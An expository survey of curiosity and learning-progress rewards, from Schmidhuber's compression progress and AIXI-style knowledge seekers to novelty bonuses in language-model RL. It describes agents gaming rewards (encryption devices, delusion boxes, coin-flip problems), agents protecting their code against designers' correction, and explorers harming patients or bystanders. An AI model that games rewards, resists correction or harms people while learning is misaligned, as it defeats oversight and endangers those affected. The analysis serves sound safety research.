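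Designers can also make it harder for an agent to collect reward by forgetting and relearning. Hou and colleagues' world model keeps training on stored experience, which slows forgetting. A stricter remedy is to reward the model only for beating its own best performance, so relearning a forgotten picture would earn no reward. Lidayan and colleagues do this with a potential based on the best accuracy reached so far.

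An agent that never forgets could still create new things for itself to learn. The clearest example concerns Schmidhuber's broader version of the progress reward.

### Compression progress

Schmidhuber extended learning progress from prediction to data compression. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), he proposes that an intelligent agent should store everything it observes and look for shorter computer programs that reproduce the data exactly. The more the agent can compress the data, the more regular and beautiful it finds them. Beauty it already knows is boring, and it is interested in improvements in compression.

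The reward is compression progress, the number of bits the agent saves when it finds a better description. If C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to store the history h with the help of the program p, including the program itself and any corrections, then

r = C(old p, h) − C(new p, h)

For example, suppose an agent has stored 1,000 bits that alternate between 0 and 1 and has not noticed the pattern. It then finds a 40-bit program that reproduces them. This saves 960 bits, so the agent earns a reward of 960. It can't earn that reward again, because the data is already compressed. The agent would earn nothing for a record of 1,000 coin flips, since no program much shorter than the record is likely to reproduce it.

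Unlike a measure based only on prediction error, this one includes the size of the model, so a program that predicts the history perfectly by storing a copy of it achieves no compression. Compression progress can also come from old data, as when a scientist finds a law that explains decades of existing measurements. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber argues that the same drive motivates infants, mathematicians, composers, comedians and artificial systems. He describes curiosity as a desire to create or discover "non-random, non-arbitrary, regular data" whose regularity the agent did not yet know.

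An agent can't save more bits than it has received, however clever it becomes. To maximize its reward over a long life, it needs data that looks incompressible at first but later turns out to have a very short description. Natural phenomena sometimes provide such data, and an agent that can build machines can produce it on demand.

### A seed of a million bits

Steve Rayhawk found such a method in 2009, and Looks published it in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010). It uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random number, the seed, into a longer sequence. The seed fully determines the sequence, but the sequence looks random to anyone who lacks the seed and has limited computing power.

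Suppose the seed has 1,000,000 bits and the generator turns it into 2,000,000:

1. The agent records the sequence. It finds no pattern and has to store all 2,000,000 bits.
2. The agent reads the seed, which was available all along.
3. It replaces the sequence with the seed and the short generator program, which together take up about 1,000,000 bits.
4. It has saved about 1,000,000 bits and earns that much compression progress.

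The reward grows with the length of the seed, without limit. According to Looks, most people would find such progress very uninteresting. The agent has learned only an arbitrary number and a fact about one machine, yet the formula gives this discovery about a thousand times the reward for finding the pattern in the alternating bits.

This differs from a noisy TV because the agent learns a real regularity in the sequence, which shortens the description. The agent would still be rewarded even if it perfectly separated reducible from irreducible uncertainty, because its uncertainty about the sequence disappears when it reads the seed.

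Looks points out that the trick depends on how the agent accounts for computing time. If the agent ignores computing time, it doesn't need the seed. It can store only the beginning of the sequence, about 1,000,000 bits, along with a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces that beginning and then generates the rest. This description is already as short as the one that uses the seed, so reading the seed doesn't shorten it.

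He also considers the speed prior, Schmidhuber's way of favouring programs that are both short and fast. The penalty for running time then grows with its logarithm. Trying every n-bit seed takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, which has a logarithm of n + log n. Looks concludes that reading the seed reduces the penalty from about n + log n to about n. For a million-bit seed, the agent would gain only log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits.

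This calculation seems to leave out the beginning of the sequence, which the search program also has to contain and which takes another n bits. In the 2010 overview, Schmidhuber gives a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the description, so saving one bit is worth as much as halving the time. By that measure, the search takes about 1,000,000 bits for the stored beginning and 1,000,020 for the running time. This total is no lower than the total for storing the whole sequence, and reading the seed again saves about 1,000,000 bits.

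| Accounting | Cost before reading the seed | Cost after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't search the seeds | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Computing is free | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Speed prior, as Looks calculates it | 1,000,020 | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Schmidhuber's measure, stored beginning included | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The figures are approximate, and the last row assumes the agent has no way to find the seed much faster than trying every possible seed. If the correction is right, a time penalty does not protect the agent, and the counterexample is stronger than Looks thought.

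Looks does not consider the problem solved, even on his own figures. The theory of compression progress is meant for agents with limited computing power, which excludes an agent that can search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ seeds.

Looks suggests weighting data so that compressing pictures of faces or the knowledge in books is worth something, but compressing the pseudorandom generator's output is worth nothing. He calls this somewhat less elegant but perhaps more practical. It also changes the theory, because the weights don't come from curiosity and someone has to choose them.

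The weights could be open to the same trick. An agent rewarded for compressing pictures of faces might build a machine that draws imaginary faces from a secret seed, study the pictures, and then read the seed. To prevent this, the designer would need weights that distinguish faces worth knowing about from faces generated only so that the agent can compress them.

### The 2009 exchange about encryption

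Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, made a similar objection to Schmidhuber in person. Schmidhuber spoke about compression progress at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis' *Gregory Benford on living longer* (2009), part of its live coverage, records the talk. The account of the exchange that followed is Yudkowsky's own, from a 2016 talk published as *AI Alignment* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works.

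According to Yudkowsky, Schmidhuber proposed that an advanced AI should aim to increase the compression of its data, because this would lead it to do science and make art. In the question period, Yudkowsky agreed that science improves compression but said the AI could improve it much more by building a device that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros with a secret key, shows the AI the encrypted stream, and then reveals the key.

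Encryption earns the agent more reward than Rayhawk's generator. Suppose the device encrypts 2,000,000 ones with a 256-bit key. The stream looks random to the agent, so it has to store all 2,000,000 bits. When it gets the key, it can replace them with the key and a short program that encrypts a string of ones. If the program takes 10,000 bits, the agent saves about 1,990,000 bits the first time. In later rounds it already has the program, so it saves all but a few hundred bits.

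An agent can't save more bits than it receives, so the device gives it very close to the maximum reward per bit observed. Science can't give much more, and most observations of nature give far less. Some are predictable from the start, so the agent saves little by learning more, while others contain noise that it can never compress. To increase its reward further, the agent would need to receive data faster, for example by building more devices and wider channels to read them.

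An agent can plan the whole cycle in advance and still earn the full reward from its own device, as long as the device chooses each key at random and keeps it hidden for a while. The agent knows that the hidden message is a row of ones and that a key is coming, but it can't predict which bits the device will produce, so it can't compress them until it has the key.

The agents of the previous sections could not have done this because their world models were too weak to learn a decryption program, and most of them had no way to build anything. The laser marks in DeepMind Lab stopped being a trap once an agent had a good enough world model, but a more capable agent is better at building the encryption device. It would escape the temptation only if it could break the encryption, and it could then switch to a longer key.

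Yudkowsky told the story to illustrate a general problem with choosing goals for AI. A designer thinks of good ways to satisfy a goal, such as science and art, and overlooks the option that satisfies it best. Yudkowsky tells the story mockingly, as an example of people who announce the one true goal for AI, and Schmidhuber might describe his own proposal differently. Rayhawk's version makes the same mathematical point, so the point holds regardless of who remembers the exchange correctly.

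Yudkowsky's account doesn't include an answer from Schmidhuber, who had probably heard the objection by 2010, since Looks thanks both him and Rayhawk for helpful discussions. The likeliest defence in Schmidhuber's published theory is the measure that penalises running time, but it makes little difference here because decrypting a stream with a known key is fast, while searching for an unknown key is slow.

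### Predicting the next breakthrough

An agent has to decide which data to spend effort on before it knows how much progress the data offers, because it can only find that out by compressing the data. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) address this problem by asking whether past progress predicts future progress.

An agent could train another network to forecast the agent's learning progress, but this is hard for three reasons. What counts as interesting changes as the agent learns. Each training example for the forecaster may require a complete round of learning. And when a model improves after training on a large batch of data, it is difficult to tell which items caused the improvement.

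Their mathematical analysis is about the shortest program that can reproduce some data within a given running time. Raising the time limit allows slower programs, and sometimes one of these is shorter than the previous shortest. Each such drop in length is a breakthrough, and they study how likely another one is, given the pattern so far.

The answer depends mainly on the stagnation length, the distance since the last drop. If it is d, the chance of another drop is roughly

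2⁻ᵈ

so each further unit without a breakthrough halves it. After ten units it has fallen by a factor of about 1,000. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter, whereas many practical methods choose tasks by the size of the latest improvement. Herrmann and Schmidhuber report that experiments with three simple computing systems agree with these trends.

The analysis counts bits of program complexity, and each additional bit raises the time limit to the longest that any program of that length can run before stopping. These limits grow faster than any computable function, and most are far beyond what a physical computer could reach. The result therefore supports a rough rule of preferring whatever has recently produced a breakthrough, but it doesn't give the number of hours an agent should wait.

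The chance of another breakthrough also depends on what kinds of data the world is likely to contain. The halving rule holds whether we assume that short data is more likely or that data with short descriptions is more likely. But when the present description is 100 bits longer than the point the search has reached, another breakthrough is about 99 times as likely under the second assumption as under the first, and the expected saving is about 2,500 times as large. Under the speed prior, the chance of another breakthrough is close to zero, because that prior favours data that fast programs can produce, and the agent would already have found those programs. Herrmann and Schmidhuber attribute part of this pessimistic result to the extreme running times in their analysis.

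The framework rates encryption devices highly. Herrmann and Schmidhuber distinguish three kinds of new data: pure noise, data with a pattern of its own, and data that reveals shorter descriptions of what the agent already has. They consider the last kind the most interesting. A decryption key is an example. It looks like noise by itself, but it lets the agent compress millions of stored bits.

The rule about stagnation would not reliably steer an agent away from such a device either, because its probabilities apply to data whose origin the agent doesn't know. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect a mature agent to supplement the rule with what it knows about particular kinds of data, and an agent that built the device knows when the next key is due.

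## Whether an ideal seeker of information would avoid these failures

Nearly all the agents discussed so far had small world models, limited memories and training that could miss the best policy. When such an agent fails, the cause may be any of these limits rather than its reward. Theorists can separate the two by studying an agent without these limits. They assume it always finds the policy with the highest expected reward, then work out what that policy does. If even this agent would watch static forever, the failure comes from the reward.

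### Agents that learn by elimination

The standard model of such an agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It starts with every hypothesis about its environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives each a starting probability that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that simulates it. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and it plans by weighing every possible future. No computer could run AIXI, and *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) presents it and its relatives as models of rational behaviour, not as practical algorithms.

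AIXI maximizes a reward from its environment. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) keeps the rest of the design but makes knowledge the goal, so the agent needs no teacher and only tries to explore its world as well as it can. This early knowledge-seeking agent prefers observations it had considered improbable.

In a world without chance, the surprisal of an observation always equals the knowledge the agent gains from it, because an observation can be improbable only if it contradicts many of the agent's hypotheses. Suppose the agent has eight equally likely hypotheses about a lever, or 3 bits of uncertainty. Under two of them the lever turns on a red light, and under the other six a blue one. If the light is red, the surprisal is log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. Two hypotheses remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the agent has also gained 2 bits of knowledge. If the light is blue,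 both figures are 0.42 bits.

If the environment also contains a fair coin that behaves the same way under all eight hypotheses, each flip has a surprisal of 1 bit but rules none of them out. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this kind of noise distracts the surprise-seeking agent from working out which environment it is in.

Two years later, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, described an agent that maximizes expected information gain. Aslanides, who built online demonstrations of these agents, lists three versions of the reward. Write ξ(e) for the probability that the agent gave to an observation e, averaged over its hypotheses, and H(w) for the entropy of its beliefs about which hypothesis is true:

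- Square: r = −ξ(e)
- Shannon: r = −log ξ(e)
- Kullback–Leibler: r = H(w) − H(w after seeing e)

The Square and Shannon rewards depend on how improbable the observation was, whatever the reason. The Kullback–Leibler reward depends only on changes in the agent's beliefs, so the agent gets no reward from the coin. A single observation can make the agent less certain and produce a negative reward, but the expected reward is never negative.

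Orseau and colleagues show that the information-seeking agent does not treat noise as information and avoids actions leading to traps it can't escape. As with the Atari agents that avoided dying, this caution needs no separate term for survival, because a trapped agent has little left to learn.

The total reward is also limited. An agent that starts with 3 bits of uncertainty can expect to gain at most 3 bits over its lifetime.

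The encryption device also gives the ideal agent much less reward. This agent can search every possible 256-bit key, so it can learn at most 256 bits from an encrypted string of two million 1s. A real system can't search every key, so it isn't automatically protected.

What counts as noise still depends on the agent's hypotheses. For example, an agent that treats a printed table of 1,000 random digits as an unknown fact about the world earns about 3,322 bits by reading it, while an agent that treats each digit as a chance event that happens when it looks earns nothing. Neither gets any reward for reading the table again. An ideal seeker of information would therefore not watch static forever, but it might read a very long book of random numbers.

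### Would it feed itself false observations?

A capable agent might tamper with its own senses instead of exploring. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent. At each step the agent can send the box a program. The box runs the program on the real observation and passes the result to the agent, which can therefore choose what it observes.

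They compare four ideal agents. The first maximizes an ordinary reward that arrives as part of its observations, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, then by their formula it uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. The second has a goal defined by its observations, so it programs the box to show that it has reached the goal. The third is rewarded for correct predictions, so it makes the box print something predictable.

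The knowledge-seeking agent has less use for the box. Its reward grows with the total starting probability of the hypotheses its observations have ruled out. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely worlds, 100 of which contain such a box. By experimenting with the box, the agent can rule out the 900 worlds without one. After that, the box only shows what the agent's own program produces, which is the same in all 100 remaining worlds, so the agent has to look at the world outside to narrow them down further. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeker may try the box but will not use it consistently.

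They argue for this but do not prove it, and their agent is the early type that seeks improbable observations in a deterministic world. A box containing a source of true randomness could attract that agent. The argument should still hold for an agent that maximizes information gain, since random output would not help it tell the 100 worlds apart.

In the second half of the paper, the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's code. The reward-maximizing agent then has a secure supply of maximum reward, which it can lose only by losing the code that maintains it. Under certain conditions, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The knowledge-seeker needs more than survival, but it too has to prevent changes to its code to go on learning.

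Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it was the only one of the four that behaved as designed. Behaving as designed is a narrower standard than safety, because an agent that protects its code from the environment would also have a reason to protect it from designers who want to correct a mistake.

### An alarm and a random display

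If the agent doesn't deceive itself, it could still choose poorly among real observations. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, test this with a machine that has an alarm and a display. The alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice:

- If it inspects, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark.
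- If it plays, the machine reveals nothing about the alarm, but the display stays on. At each display step it shows a digit that depends on the button pressed, in a colour that depends on a fair coin flip.

Display steps alternate with alarm steps. In both modes, the agent can observe whether the alarm rings on alarm steps. It knows the display's rule from the start, so it can learn nothing from the display.

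Viteri and colleagues count one policy as exploring at least as well as another if its observations could be used to convincingly imitate the other's, whichever world is real. An agent that inspected can imitate the record of one that played by copying the alarm observations and flipping coins for the colours. An agent that played can't reliably imitate the record of one that inspected, because it never saw the answer and can't infer it from the alarm's silence, since the alarm might still ring later. In the worst case, its guess is no better than a coin flip. Inspecting is therefore the better way to explore.

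A pseudo-count reward leads the agent to play. Here the reward is 1/√(N + 1) for an observation the agent has already seen N times. After inspecting, the agent sees almost only zeros, because the machine reports both a dark display and a silent alarm as 0. Over 64 steps, no inspecting policy can earn more than 18, while an agent that keeps pressing the same display button earns at least 18.2. Viteri and colleagues prove that for 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes expected reward plays.

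A reward for surprisal also leads the agent to play, at any discount factor between 0 and 1. The inspection answer comes with its own random colour, so either choice begins with one of four equally likely observations, which gives 2 bits of surprisal. After that, the live display gives 1 bit at every display step, while the dark one gives none.

The alarm widens the gap. Viteri and colleagues give the agent a starting belief of 1/2 that the alarm will never ring, 1/4 that it will ring at the first alarm step, 1/8 at the second and so on. An agent that has inspected expects 0.5 bits of surprisal from the first alarm step. An agent that has played expects 0.81 bits, because it still doesn't know whether the alarm will ring at all. The agent thus gets reward for remaining ignorant as well as for watching coin flips.

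**Information gain.** With discounting, an agent rewarded for information gain inspects. Inspection provides 1 bit of information at once, and the random colours count for nothing. The formulas in the paper lead to these returns, in bits:

| Discount factor | Surprisal if it inspects | Surprisal if it plays | Information if it inspects | Information if it plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.68 | 8.01 | 1.68 | 1.27 |
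| 0.99 | 2.96 | 53.7 | 1.96 | 1.91 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 3 | Unlimited | 2 | 2 |

Looking further ahead makes a surprise-seeking agent favor the noise more strongly, as it did in the choice between the corridor and the screen. More computing power would not help, because these returns already assume perfect planning. An agent rewarded for empowerment also plays, because the buttons control the display only when it is on.

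### Where rewards for learning can still go wrong

The last row of the table shows a subtler failure. Without discounting, information gain gives the same return of 2 bits to every policy, so the agent has no reason to inspect.

The tie arises because an agent that plays will eventually hear any alarm that rings. If the alarm never rings, the agent grows more confident that it never will, and is about 99.9% sure after ten silent alarm steps. Its expected uncertainty shrinks towards zero, and over an infinite life it gains as much information as an agent that inspected. But it can never rule out a later alarm, whereas the agent that inspected knew the answer after one step.

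The failure is mild, since any discounting or fixed deadline for earning reward removes it. It also depends on the demanding standard that the imitation must succeed even in worlds with minute probabilities. The practical lesson for designers is that an agent with unlimited patience gains nothing by learning a fact now instead of later.

A worse failure affects absolute movement and Hellinger movement, two other rewards for changes in belief that Orseau and colleagues had proposed alongside information gain. Absolute movement adds up the sizes of the changes in the hypotheses' probabilities. Hellinger movement adds up the squared changes in the square roots of those probabilities. Neither rewards the agent for observing pure noise, and both lead it to inspect in the alarm example.

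Viteri and colleagues tested these rewards in a world that contains four unknown yes-or-no facts, making 16 equally likely possibilities. The agent can learn all four facts at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never discover the fourth. Without discounting, the returns are:

| Reward | Four facts at once | Three facts in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Absolute movement | 1.875 | 3 |
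| Hellinger movement | 1.5 | 1.76 |

Under absolute movement, the first fact moves eight probabilities from 1/16 down to 0 and the other eight from 1/16 up to 1/8. These 16 changes of 1/16 give a reward of 1. Each later fact also earns 1. If the agent learns all the facts at once, 15 probabilities fall by 1/16 and one rises by 15/16, for a reward of only 1.875.

The two movement rewards are like the distance a hiker walks, which increases on a winding path, while expected information gain is like the height the hiker gains, which depends only on the start and finish. An agent that maximizes either movement reward will give up knowledge for a longer path, both without discounting and at discount factors of 0.9 and above. Filtering out noise would not fix this, because both formulas already reward only genuine learning.

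Viteri and colleagues prove that, when there are finitely many possible worlds and the reward is undiscounted information gain, a policy that explores strictly better than another always earns a strictly higher return. If some policy explores at least as well as every alternative, the policies with the highest return are exactly those that explore this well. Both results also require finite numbers of possible actions and observations, and starting beliefs that give every possible world a nonzero probability.

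The finite number of worlds matters because information gain is an average over worlds, while good exploration requires meeting the standard in each one. If 16 worlds are equally likely and the average imitation error is 0.001, the error in any one world is at most 0.016. In the alarm example, the alarm could ring after any delay, so there are infinitely many worlds, and their probabilities shrink towards zero. The average error can then shrink to zero even though some world always has a large error.

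The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent can learn everything. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, a machine holds two hidden bits, reveals whichever one the agent asks for and then shows only zeros, so no policy can learn both bits, whatever the reward. They also construct a score that rewards every improvement in exploration for any set of worlds, finite or infinite, but no algorithm can calculate it in general.

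All these results describe policies that maximize a reward exactly, which a trained agent may never discover. The agent may also learn something from an early trial that the best policy would not have revealed, for example by inspecting once before it settles on playing. Practical systems can only approximate information gain, and approximations such as disagreement among several world models can fail when the noise is very varied. In theory, then, the goal of gaining information does not lead an agent to watch static endlessly, but an engineer who wants to build an agent with that goal still has to find a way to measure information gain.

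### Exploring enough to succeed everywhere

Better exploration can also be more dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that explore to earn a task reward. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from its current position. This requirement is weak in one respect, because an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit can meet it by doing as well as is possible there.

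AIXI doesn't meet this standard, because it may stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until an unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875 per step on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give a reward of 1 has fallen to about 1 in 103. Trying again is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying and won't find out if the reward changes to 1 at step 200.

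BayesExp and Inq, two other agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss, explore more. They pursue the task reward most of the time but switch to seeking information when there is enough to learn. BayesExp is asymptotically optimal in a slightly weaker sense, which requires only that the average shortfall vanish. Inq meets the full definition if it discounts rewards in the usual way.

Cohen and colleagues prove that any such agent must keep trying everything. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

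1. Suppose an agent has jumped off a certain ledge a few times, gained nothing, and decides never to do it again.
2. Imagine another world that is identical up to this point, but where one more jump would bring the maximum reward forever. A program could simulate this world, so the agent has to succeed there too.
3. The agent has had the same experience in both worlds, so it also stops jumping in the imagined one and misses the reward.
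4. An agent that succeeds in every computable environment therefore can't stop. Whenever a situation keeps recurring, it must try every computable course of action there again and again.

One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never rule out that he was missing a great opportunity.

If a course of action destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, that is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000. An agent that never stops trying will therefore be destroyed with probability 1, unless at some point it becomes unable to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but an autopilot that can no longer crash the aircraft has probably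 lost control of it.

The theorem assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum possible, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. The theorem also gives no time limit for the agent's end, which may come after an extremely long time. An agent can avoid this end if its designers do not require it to succeed in every computable environment. AIXI, for example, gives up that success by deciding that further exploration is not worth the risk.

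This result doesn't contradict the finding that a pure information seeker avoids inescapable traps. The theorem concerns agents whose reward comes from the environment, and its proof depends on requiring them to eventually do well in every environment they might face. A pure information seeker doesn't have to meet that requirement, and it counts the loss of future learning against an action. BayesExp seeks information only in bursts of limited length, which may be why it doesn't fully account for what it could have learned afterwards.

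### The price of an answer

Rewarding information gain stops an agent from watching noise forever, but the reward depends only on the agent's beliefs before and after an observation. Two experiments that teach the agent the same thing therefore earn the same reward, whatever else they do. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a drug is poisonous. It can test the drug on cells, or give it to patients and get the same answer ten steps sooner. At a discount factor of 0.99, the later answer is worth about 10% less, so the agent gives the drug to patients unless harming them would reduce what it can learn afterwards. The agent likewise protects itself only so that it can keep learning, which gives it no reason to protect people when harming them would not limit its learning.

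The theorem about asymptotically optimal agents also covers events other than the agent's destruction. Under the same assumptions, an agent that explores enough to succeed everywhere will eventually bring about any event that stays within its reach, which would include an injury to a bystander.

Cohen and colleagues respond with an agent called Mentee, which decides when to explore but lets a mentor choose its actions while it does. Mentee is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information. They prove that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that it hands over control less and less often. In a simple simulated environment where some mistakes were permanent, it did better than both a weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but the designers must be able to trust it not to cause the harm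 they fear, because Mentee's calculation of information gain does nothing to prevent that harm.

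## Novelty and difficulty rewards in language model training

Researchers designed the rewards discussed so far for agents in mazes, games and imagined universes. They now use similar rewards to train language models, whose actions are pieces of text. In many of these systems a program also checks whether each answer is correct, which limits how much reward a model can get from novelty alone.

### Training on checkable answers

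A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model practises on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has four steps:

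1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software turns each reward into an advantage, A = (r − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

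If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Reinforcement learning makes answers that already work more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives. The entropy of its choices can drop sharply, which researchers call entropy collapse. The damage shows in the difference between pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 answers is correct. A model that gives the same answer every time scores no higher on pass@16 than on pass@1.

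### Paying for unusual answers

To restore variety, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting how often the model had given similar answers. Their software sorted answers into cells by content, but most answers landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts were of little use. They then rewarded the model for the average surprisal of its own text. For an answer of T tokens, the bonus is

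B = −(1/T) Σ log π(token | question, earlier tokens)

where π is the probability the model gave to the token that it wrote.

The surprise here comes from the model's own random choices, whereas a curious agent in a maze is surprised by its environment. A model that picked every token uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 would get a bonus of ln 100,000, or about 11.5, for every page of gibberish. Practice would not reduce this, so the model would in effect carry its own noisy TV. Dai and colleagues anticipated the problem and capped the bonus:

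total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap, and ω is a weight that falls during training. With κ = 4 and ω = 1, a wrong answer with a reward of −1 can't score above −0.75, however strange its text is.

Dai and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and tested it on four sets of maths problems. The bonus raised average accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6%. When they kept ω constant, so that the bonus never faded, accuracy ended at 48.2%, the same as without the bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly. The bonus was capped under every schedule, so this comparison doesn't show how much the cap contributes.

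*ExTra* sets a stricter condition. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, pay for novelty only when the answer is correct:

novelty = 1 − (similarity to the most similar stored answer), if correct

novelty = 0, if wrong

A separate small network measures similarity in meaning, so a paraphrase earns little reward. The software multiplies the novelty by a weight γ and adds the result to the advantage. On six maths benchmarks, this reward raised a small model's average pass@1 from 47.1% to 51.1% and its pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. The full method, which also restarts failed attempts from promising partial solutions, reached 52.0% and 73.2%.

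Hu and colleagues then varied γ in the full method:

| Weight γ | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

At γ = 5 the model did worse than with ordinary training, even though wrong answers still earned no novelty reward. The formula suggests this happened because, for correct answers, novelty could count more than correctness. When half the answers in a group are correct, a correct answer has an advantage of 1, and a novelty of 0.4 adds 2 more.

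**A fixed standard of novelty.** Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a model on logic puzzles alone and tested it on maths. On hard maths problems, ordinary reinforcement learning cut the number of tentative hypotheses per answer from 2.0 to 0.6, and the number of times the model backtracked from 0.41 to 0.08. Their bonus favours correct answers that a frozen copy of the model, saved before reinforcement learning, finds surprising. Each answer's score is the average surprisal of its 100 most surprising tokens, because the answers run to about 25,000 tokens and most of those are predictable. The reward is

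R = r + 0.1z

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the score differs from the average for correct answers to the same problem. The software limits z to between −2 and 2, so the bonus never exceeds 0.2.

If the current model did the scoring, the standard would drift towards whatever that model now writes. Scoring with a frozen copy prevents this. But a curiosity reward usually fades as the scoring model learns, and a frozen copy doesn't learn, so an unusual style keeps earning the reward until the other correct answers share it.

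On a set of 100 hard maths problems, pass@32 rose from 29% with ordinary training to 36% with the frozen-copy bonus, while pass@1 rose only from 2.8% to 3.2%. On the training puzzles, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 66.7% on one puzzle and fell from 79.5% to 46.0% on another. In small pilot runs, two variants of a rival method based on entropy fell below the baseline. These variants differ from the frozen-copy bonus in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one safeguard.

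**Curiosity without a checker.** Summaries and conversations have no answer key, so developers often train a second network, the reward model, to imitate human preferences and use its score as the reward. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added the prediction-error reward of Pathak and colleagues to this method. A small network predicts the features φ of the text after the next token, and the bonus is

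½‖φ̂ − φ‖, if the chosen token was not the model's most likely one

0, if it was

The new text is the old text plus the chosen token, so no randomness remains once the predictor knows the token. The prediction error should therefore be reducible, unlike the error on a screen of static.

In a summarization test with Gemma-2B, the bonus raised the share of distinct word sequences from 0.21 to 0.28 and the reward model's score from 0.90 to 0.95. When Sun and colleagues applied the bonus to every token, variety stayed about the same but the score fell to 0.88, slightly below the 0.90 reached without any bonus. The same reward model supplied both the training reward and the score, so the scores are weaker evidence about quality than a checker would provide.

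### Paying a model to set problems

In self-play, a language model also writes the problems. One model, the problem-setter, proposes a task and another, the solver, attempts it several times. Often they are the same network with different instructions. Designers want problems at the edge of the solver's ability, so they base the setter's reward on the solve rate s, the fraction of attempts that succeed. There are two common formulas, both of which pay nothing when s is 0 or 1:

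- Difficulty: 1 − s
- Peak at one half: 1 − 2|s − 0.5|

The first formula gives a reward of 0.9 for a problem that the solver gets right one time in ten, and the second gives 0.2. The argument for giving the highest reward at a 50% success rate is that right-or-wrong rewards vary most there, which gives methods like GRPO a strong training signal.

The evidence for the peak is mixed. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) report in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* that a system called R-Zero successfully used a reward with this peak. They tried such a reward in another system, Absolute Zero Reasoner, where the model writes small programming tasks and the software checks answers by running code. Final accuracy was 2% lower than with the original reward. They conclude that R-Zero's gains came from its other components. The drop is small and they do not trace it to bad problems, so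 it is not evidence of a noisy-TV failure.

Such a failure could still happen. Suppose the setter writes a program that prints the result of a fair coin flip, and the software runs it afresh to check each attempt. The solver is right half the time whatever it answers, and that is the solve rate at which the setter's reward is highest. Training might raise the solve rate on a learnable problem from 0.5 to 0.9, which would lower the setter's reward from 1 to 0.2, but the reward for the coin program would stay at 1.

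If the software instead stores one result as the answer key, the setter gets a reward only while the solver keeps varying its guesses. A solver that always answers "heads" has a solve rate of 0 or 1 on each problem, so the setter gets no reward. Entropy collapse in the solver could therefore end this noisy-TV failure.

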